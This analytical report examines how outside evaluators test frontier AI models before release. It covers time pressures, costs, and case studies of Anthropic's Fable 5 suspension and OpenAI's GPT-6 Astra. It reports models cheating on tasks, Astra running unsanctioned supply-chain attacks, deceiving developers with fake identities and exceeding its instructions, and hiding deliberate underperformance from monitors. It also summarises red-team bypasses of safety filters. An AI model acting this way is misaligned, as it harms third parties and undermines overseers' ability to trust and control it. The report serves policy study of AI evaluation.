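Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can use existing tools and public benchmarks to find obvious weaknesses, but usually have no time for custom tests or reruns. More time therefore gives them a better chance of finding abilities the model has but did not show at first. It also reduces false alarms, which also helps the developer.

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much checking a single estimate can require. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff read them and confirmed 14. Counting those as failures reduced the model's estimated time horizon, at 50% reliability, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The staff also read failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, and excluding these raised the estimate to nearly three and a half hours. METR did not complete a fully fair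 comparison between its own harness and OpenAI's. It thought none of this would change its conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds it had studied, so in this case more time would probably have made the report tidier without changing the conclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to evaluate because METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left several long, informative tasks with no data, which new versions without the loopholes might have provided. METR still concluded that the model could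 not fully automate AI research, but it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress.

Extra time also lets evaluators retest a model after a repair, a step that was missing before the launch of Claude Opus 4. A testing window that ends on launch day leaves no time for a retest before release.

More days would not let evaluators answer every question. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, which are very hard to find by sending the model requests. More access can make up for some lost time. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next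 word need fewer runs to get a reliable result. But they also need time to use the access, and if a company hands over a large file of technical information a week before launch, they probably can't read it in time.

Short testing periods can still be useful. In its one week with Opus 4.6, CAISI ran hundreds of hacking challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. In its brief work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI measured how well the model recognised tests, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* uses that result to interpret the company's own study of the model's internal workings. An evaluator with tests ready to run probably learns more in the first week than in any later one.

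### What it costs the developer

The direct burden on developers is mostly staff time. Engineers have to set up access, answer questions and fix faults, often while they are preparing the launch. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. AI Lab Watch could not see why, since the simplest kind of access is much like the connection customers get. A possible explanation is in the log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where even a fairly simple arrangement involved two checkpoints, separate connections for viewing the model's reasoning, a questionnaire and a bug. Developers also have to run their own tests in the same days. Anthropic left out three of the 40 challenges in a hacking benchmark for Opus 4.6 because of infrastructure and time constraints.

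Leaks are a second drawback. An evaluator learns roughly when a product will launch and what it can do, and may hold transcripts of it misbehaving. Deeper access exposes more, including ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can keep these risks manageable with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a named contact person for the evaluator. That seems right for ordinary access but less certain for access to a model's internal workings, which could help a thief reconstruct parts of the model.

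If external testing delays a launch, the delay is likely to be its largest cost. Testing causes a delay only when it takes longer than the work the developer has to do anyway. If an evaluator starts four weeks earlier on a nearly finished checkpoint, the company may lose no revenue.

### An invented example

Suppose testing does delay the launch. All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. One week of outside testing finds the fault 60% of the time, and four weeks find it 80% of the time. Each week of delay costs $100 million. A fault that nobody finds before launch costs the company $2 billion in lost business and repairs, and costs society as a whole, including the company, $20 billion.

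One week of testing has a 6% chance of preventing the loss (10% times 60%). That is worth 120 million dollars to the company, which gains 20 million after subtracting the 100 million cost of the delay. Four weeks have an 8% chance, worth 160 million to the company, but the delay costs 400 million. The company would lose 240 million, so it will prefer one week. Society gains 1.1 billion from one week (1.2 billion minus 100 million) and 1.2 billion from four weeks (1.6 billion minus 400 million), so four weeks are better for society.

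| Loss that the decision-maker counts | One week of testing | Four weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (the company) | +$20 million | −$240 million |
| $10 billion (the company, if liable for more of the harm) | +$500 million | +$400 million |
| $20 billion (society, or a fully liable company) | +$1,100 million | +$1,200 million |

The company can make this choice without being reckless. It tests for a week because it gains more from that week than it loses, and it stops there because others would bear most of the harm from a missed fault.

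Liability would make the company pay for more of that harm, but it would have to be heavy to change the company's choice. The three extra weeks cost 300 million dollars and prevent the loss in a further 2% of cases, so they are worthwhile to the company only if it expects to bear more than 15 billion dollars of the damage. If courts made it bear 10 billion, half of the total, it would still stop after one week. A company worth less than 15 billion could go bankrupt before paying that much, and would have little reason to consider damage beyond what it could pay. Liability also requires someone to prove afterwards that the model caused the harm.

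A fixed minimum of four weeks of testing would get the same result without a lawsuit. Compared with one week, the company would be $260 million worse off and society as a whole $100 million better off. If the rule applied to every developer, the company would probably lose less, because part of its loss from delay is business that goes to rivals, and they would have to wait too.

But a fixed minimum can also be too strict. Suppose the model is a minor update with only a 1% chance of the same fault. Society then gains 20 million dollars from one week of evaluation and loses 240 million from four, the same figures as the company's in the first case. This is a good reason to make the required time depend on how new or capable the model is, as AEF-1's wording suggests.

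The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If four weeks of testing found the fault 75% of the time instead of 80%, society would gain equally from one week of testing and four. If delay cost society more than about 133 million dollars a week, the shorter test would be better for society too. Delay may also cost society a different amount than it costs the company. The company loses sales when customers switch to a rival, but most of that is not a loss to society. Customers who go without a useful model also lose benefits that don't appear in the company's accounts.

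The example also assumes that the developer can repair any known fault at no further cost, that a missed fault always does its full damage, and that the company's own staff would not have found it. Each assumption may overstate the value of testing. The example also allows only two test lengths, which may understate that value. With the same numbers, if a two-week test found the fault 75% of the time, society would gain $1.3 billion, more than from a one-week or four-week test. The company would lose $50 million, so it would still stop after one week.

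## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, from limited access to suspension

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic kept one powerful model from the public, released its successor, and then had to withdraw the successor for almost three weeks. No outside finding is known to have changed the decisions to withhold the first model and release the second. A report by researchers at Amazon led to the withdrawal, because the US government acted on it.

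| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
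| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### The restriction of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

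Anthropic offered the model only through Project Glasswing, which it set up to give access to 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic seems to have restricted access to the model because of its own tests. It wrote in the model's system card that its staff had seen a large jump in hacking ability and that it restricted access because of what they found, though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. Anthropic considered their results in its overall risk assessment but did not mention them when explaining the restriction.

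The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation after Anthropic had restricted access to the model, and the results supported that choice. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* refers to the 7 April announcement as a past event. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that the institute had early access, so Anthropic may have seen some results privately. But many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so limited access had probably begun in March.

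The institute's main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. With only ten attempts, the result is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

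The first version of the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version later completed this one too. The institute's April results were therefore a lower bound on what models of this kind could soon do.

### Whether cost explains the restriction

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic might have restricted Mythos Preview because it was too expensive to serve to everyone. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million each on average, and set the price after that at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 cost only $10 and $50 in June. Even then, Anthropic seems to have been short of computing power. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative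 version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that most subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra charge only until 22 June, and then pay for it separately until Anthropic could make it a standard feature again.

But cost does not explain the form of the restriction. A company short of computing power can charge a high price or cap each customer's use. It doesn't need to choose customers for their role in maintaining software, or forbid them to use the model for anything else. The June release is even stronger evidence, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold the version with safeguards against hacking to everyone and kept the other for selected partners.

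The safety explanation also convinced some people outside the company, including Willison (2026), who published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement.

Both explanations can be true. If Anthropic could not have served a mass market in April anyway, restricting access cost it little revenue and brought publicity and closer ties with large customers. The decision is then weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution is expensive.

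### What outsiders found before the June release

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models like Mythos Preview widely, once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, whose safety depended on its safeguards. Without them, the underlying model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then on general sale.

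The most important protection is a two-stage filter. A small detector reads the model's internal signals during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter should still reach only harmless material.

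Several outside groups tried to get past these safeguards. They looked for narrow bypasses, which work for one task, and for a universal bypass, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks. Anthropic reported their results in the system card for the two models.

| Tester | What it attacked | Time or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; unfinished at release | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
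| Gray Swan, public contest | Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow bypasses, both for simpler tasks |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier bypass, about five more on another method | A bypass that exploited a Firefox flaw and several for simpler tasks, none universal |
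| 10a Labs | Mostly similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No bypass for creating ransomware |
| ALICE | Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known bypasses; time not stated | No answers to harmful single requests |

The unnamed partner's perfect result and UK AISI's quick success are consistent, because the partner tried publicly available bypasses while the institute's specialists developed their own. The safeguards apparently stopped people who copy known methods but could not fully stop experts. The contests also probably underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after the filter blocked them.

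Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not claim they were perfect. UK AISI had partial success against them in less time, and thought that changes to its method might produce complete attacks. It described its findings as interim results from "a compressed testing window" and warned against using them to compare Fable 5 with other models. METR, which had tested Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research, likewise told Anthropic that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

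Anthropic launched Fable 5 before UK AISI had finished its work. Anthropic's best argument for doing so was that the safeguards had improved a lot. Its own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. But a successful attacker had more to gain from Fable 5, so the comparison overstates how much safer it was.

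The system card contains some evidence of hurry. Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on making the filters robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise later. This was a fairly responsible way to hurry, since most of the burden fell on customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. It does not explain why the launch could not wait for UK AISI. TechCentral.ie noted that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing, but there is no evidence that this determined the launch date.

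### The report from Amazon and the export controls

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

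The think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it an escalation and says companies will need to consider controls based on their users' nationality.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also broken the safeguards, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass.

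Amazon had a commercial interest in the outcome. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a partner in Project Glasswing, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud business. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon distributed the earlier model from the day Anthropic announced it. Amazon also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI models. On balance, it probably stood to lose from a suspension, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem to harm Anthropic. Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of the report, which leaves open whether Amazon sent it to officials and whether it expected this response.

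CNAS and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened just before the order. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. Anthropic says that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Both accounts may be accurate if officials raised the problem in conversation and Anthropic considered it too minor to justify withdrawing the model. In that case, they disagreed mainly about who should judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic had at most three days to respond, since the model had been public for only that long.

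### Whether the finding was minor

Anthropic's main argument is that the Amazon researchers could have got everything they got from Fable 5 elsewhere. Its staff repeated the work with other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models they tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If this is right, the reported outputs gave an attacker no advantage.

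This is good evidence about the outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about the bypass. A method that works on easy vulnerabilities may also work on difficult ones, and the model behind the filter could exploit far more than Haiku 4.5 can. Someone would have to try the same method on harder tasks to find out. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, says that the method exposed no abilities unique to its most powerful models, and that researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

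Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only that the model had identified minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had written code for an attack. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the filter should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find counts as low risk, and the filter blocks some of it only as a safety margin, while developing attacks counts as high risk. By Anthropic's own categories, part of what Amazon obtained was therefore high risk, even if it was of no practical use to an attacker.

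The finding was probably still minor. The government allowed Fable 5 to return with a filter aimed at this one method, and would have been unlikely to do so if it had discovered a much broader vulnerability.

Anthropic also argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. This is persuasive, because UK AISI had also broken the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and the government did not use export controls against that model. The government could reply that the same bypass is more dangerous in a more capable model. That would justify a stricter standard for Fable 5, but the government did not tell Anthropic what the standard was.

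### The terms of return

During the suspension, Anthropic sent senior safety and security staff to meet with the Commerce Department, according to an Axios report relayed by Willison. Axios said one option was to make the models' safeguards impossible to bypass, though it noted that this may not be achievable, and the eventual terms were less demanding.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the method from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

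Anthropic also published commitments to the US government, including the Commerce Department and its testing centre. It promised that when a new model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test both. If someone discovers a significant way to bypass the safeguards, Anthropic promised to investigate quickly, notify officials and let them test the fix. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

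It is unclear whether the government demanded any of these commitments in exchange for lifting the controls. Anthropic described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. They are also hard to measure, because Anthropic did not say how many days of testing officials would get, whether they could publish their results, or what would happen if they asked for a delay. The government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so early access on its own would not have prevented the dispute.

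The third part of the settlement is a shared scale for the severity of bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic draft gives each bypass a score on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different hacking tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
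- How easily could an attacker discover or obtain it?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. If the answer to the first question is that the attacker gains nothing, scoring stops and the bypass is rated level 0.

The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would be at level 0. The rule makes sense, since there is little point in an emergency response to something any model will do on request. But Anthropic wrote the rule just after a dispute that it would have settled in Anthropic's favour. The score can also depend on which tasks the finder tried. If researchers demonstrate a bypass only on easy tasks, it may look harmless until someone tries it on a hard one.

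Another weakness is that the draft compares a bypass with what other tools can already do, and that standard changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it would have been severe then but would be at level 0 now, because every scanner can detect it. That is reasonable for a flaw everyone knows about, but less so when the comparison is with other AI models. If two developers sell equally dangerous models with equally weak filters, each can truthfully say that a bypass of its own model adds nothing to what the other's already provides. Reviewers have discretion to raise the score in such a case, but the draft does not require them to.

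### What state power changed

UK AISI's bypass appears to have been at least as serious as Amazon's. It got answers to questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and sometimes several steps of an attack. Anthropic described it in the system card and launched the model anyway. Three days later, Amazon's report led to the model being withdrawn from every customer. On the public evidence, the severity of the two findings does not explain the different outcomes, though officials may have known things they did not publish. A more likely explanation is that UK AISI could only report what it found, while the US government could order Anthropic to act.

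The order took the decision away from a company that wanted to keep selling the model and believed it was safe. A good argument for such a power is that nobody knows how far a bypass extends in the first days after its discovery. During that time, a government can reasonably prefer a suspension it can lift later to the risk of an attack it cannot undo.

However, export controls were a poor tool for this purpose. They restrict a technology by nationality, but American criminals could also exploit a faulty filter. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left the bypass available to every American user. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users defended important software and already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's filter was supposed to block. They lost the model for at least two weeks. The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too, some of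 whom might have helped repair the filter.

Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Under such a process, which would have been only slightly slower, officials might have shown Anthropic the evidence, given it a few days to fix the problem, and published their reasons if they then ordered a suspension.

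The threat of suspension gives developers a reason to finish testing before they launch, but that reason may be weaker than it seems. A one-week delay is certain to cost seven days of sales. If a day of suspension costs the same as a day of delay, the extra week of testing pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of an 18-day suspension by about 39 percentage points. A suspension probably costs more per day, because it also disrupts existing customers and damages the company's reputation, but it still has to be fairly likely before it changes a launch date.

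Developers might also respond by making it harder for outsiders to look for faults, but Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5. It has since promised the US government more access before future releases. However, its refusal to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the September launch caused concern in the British government, according to Ticong. The refusal may be partly because only selected US organisations could use the new model at first. There is no public evidence that it was connected to the June order.

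## GPT-6 Astra released in stages, GPT-6.1 Astra held back

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of hacking risk, and dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. The US government had forced the suspension of Fable 5 in June, but there is no public sign that a government ordered either company to hold back its models in these later cases. Both companies seem to have relied mainly on their own tests.

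### From warning to release in four weeks

The top level in OpenAI's safety framework is called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It based this on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and promised that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

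On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

When the rollout began on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 92% of requests for code demonstrating an attack under Daybreak Blue, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards.

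OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions during tool use and can stop a task. The monitor takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI's own tests gave stronger grounds for the Critical rating than outside tests did. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, then needed another 12 to adapt it to the official version, which had more protections. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target,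 which is what the Critical level concerns. OpenAI did not argue for a lower rating, although it could have used that result to do so.

UK AISI later produced evidence that supports the rating. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The institute published the results on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release.

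### Who tested Astra from outside

OpenAI's system card describes work by several outside groups.

| Tester | Access | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Pre-release model, including its written reasoning, for a "limited" time | Unrequested attacks in simulated hacking exercises; no sabotage of safety research; greater ability to reason without writing it down |
| Apollo Research | Near-final model for three days, with written reasoning visible for two | Very few falsified data labels, but frequent signs that the model recognised a test |
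| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards | Its highest scores yet on virology tests; refusal of 82.9% of the requests that should be refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Irregular | Tests in isolated environments | A large rise in hacking ability, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| Gray Swan | Model with safeguards | Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
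| Four unnamed private firms | A test connection that showed which safeguards blocked a request | No bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

The tests were broad, and some testers had better access than a customer would get. But OpenAI seems to have spent most of the weeks of delay on its own work. Apollo had three days, as little time as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because OpenAI had no near-final version to share until late August. Apollo again concluded that it had learned little about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time and partly because Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

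UK AISI also ran out of time while testing whether Astra could evade monitoring, which matters because OpenAI's new monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. The institute found that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how its reasoning should look in 93% of cases, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. The institute made no overall claim because it could not finish testing whether Astra would evade a monitor during longer tasks.

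In OpenAI's own tests, too, monitors usually missed deliberate underperformance when Astra had been told to hide it. They did much better at catching sabotage when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but said it released the model anyway because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. The case for release therefore depended heavily on those alignment tests.

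### What OpenAI credits to outsiders

OpenAI does not attribute any of Astra's access limits to an outside finding. It named no outside evaluator when it announced the limits on 1 September. In the system card, it says that its experience using Astra internally shaped the new monitor, and that its own searches found new ways around the safeguards, which it then fixed.

OpenAI credits outsiders most clearly when discussing later models. It says a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts helped it expand the list of safeguards it is considering for models that reach the Critical level in biology.

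Outside results may still have affected the release. OpenAI asked the private firms to submit records of their attacks so that its staff could fix any weaknesses. Its leaders also relied on an internal safeguards report, published only in summary. OpenAI has not said which outside findings, if any, led it to restrict the launch further.

### UK AISI's supply-chain finding

One outside finding contradicted OpenAI's case for release. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install, for example when someone slips malicious code into a free library that many programs use. UK AISI had seen reports of AI models carrying out such attacks on real projects, so it built a test based on them. The model gets a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulate everything the model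 interacts with, including the internet.

Astra often went outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for software outside the task, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made harmless contributions first to win their trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that it posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

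AISI published its figures on 28 September. With the filters against hacking switched off, the pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The two newer models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's and Apollo's tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on planted systems outside the task | 0% | 55.4% |
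| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Apollo: falsified data labels | 0.17% | 36% |
| UK AISI: completed supply-chain attacks | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Skill may explain part of the reversal, since completing such an attack is hard and Astra is the better hacker. But UK AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity. A more likely explanation is that good behaviour in one setting did not carry over to another. OpenAI penalises cheating in training, and its own test offered only two planted targets. OpenAI warned that a score of zero on that test was limited evidence about other tasks.

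The finding has weaknesses too. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. However, UK AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them. Clearer instructions also made the behaviour much rarer. In OpenAI's launch results, it appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet more explicitly.

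### What OpenAI knew, and what changed

Those launch results are in the system card dated 3 September, and its change log lists no later addition to that part. OpenAI therefore had the basic finding before it released the model, though it hasn't said how many days before. The system card gives a rate of 12%, while UK AISI later reported 29.2%, and it does not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, which may explain the difference. OpenAI may not have known when it launched Astra that the older model had done better.

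There is no evidence that the finding changed the release. By 1 September, OpenAI had announced the two safeguards that might stop such an attack, the hacking filters and the new monitor. UK AISI agreed that the standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The system card does not report a run of the same test with the safeguards on, which would show whether they block it.

UK AISI's finding also had little effect on how OpenAI described the model. In its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and did not mention the finding. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for the same omission. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair. OpenAI did publish the finding in the system card,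 which is more than some developers do.

Releasing Astra was still defensible. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, had added filters and a monitor, and could withdraw it. But an outside test had given OpenAI a reason to doubt the argument that better alignment made up for weaker monitoring, and OpenAI released the model without publicly answering that doubt.

### Whose tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

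News that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra came on 28 September, the day UK AISI published its figures. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it needed stronger protections after tests revealed concerning autonomous behaviour (AP, 2026). According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

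Public evidence does not settle whether UK AISI influenced OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The shared date is weak evidence that it did, because OpenAI had already known of the institute's finding for at least 25 days. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says that OpenAI held the model back for exactly the kind of behaviour UK AISI had found, but gives no source. The behaviour does sound similar, and UK AISI may have influenced the decision indirectly by showing OpenAI what to look for in the next model.

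OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. The week before, Australia's prime minister had confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics. This followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. If a model that OpenAI already knew to exceed its instructions had been involved in another incident, the company could have lost customers and faced stricter regulation.

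TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra went on general release about two weeks before UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. If that model replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers got a new Astra about two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended date in October.

GPT-6.2 Astra was better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it solved the Zero Energy test in all 12 attempts, though UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage it. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards, and that users needed extra vetting for wider access. OpenAI had reportedly held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to go beyond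 its instructions. The test measured skill at an assigned task, so it does not show whether OpenAI had fixed that tendency.

### Whether cheaper models lowered the price of waiting

OpenAI had other new models to sell while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol, which it describes as a highly capable, lower-cost alternative to Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra's performance at about a fifth of the cost, followed around the time of the hold.

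A cheap substitute may recover only a small part of the revenue lost during a hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned OpenAI $100 million a week. During the hold, OpenAI still earns half of that from customers who stay with GPT-6 Astra at the same price. The other customers want something new and would otherwise go to a rival, so the hold costs $50 million a week. If they all take GPT-6.1 Sol and pay a fifth of what they would have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI recovers $10 million a week and still loses $40 million.

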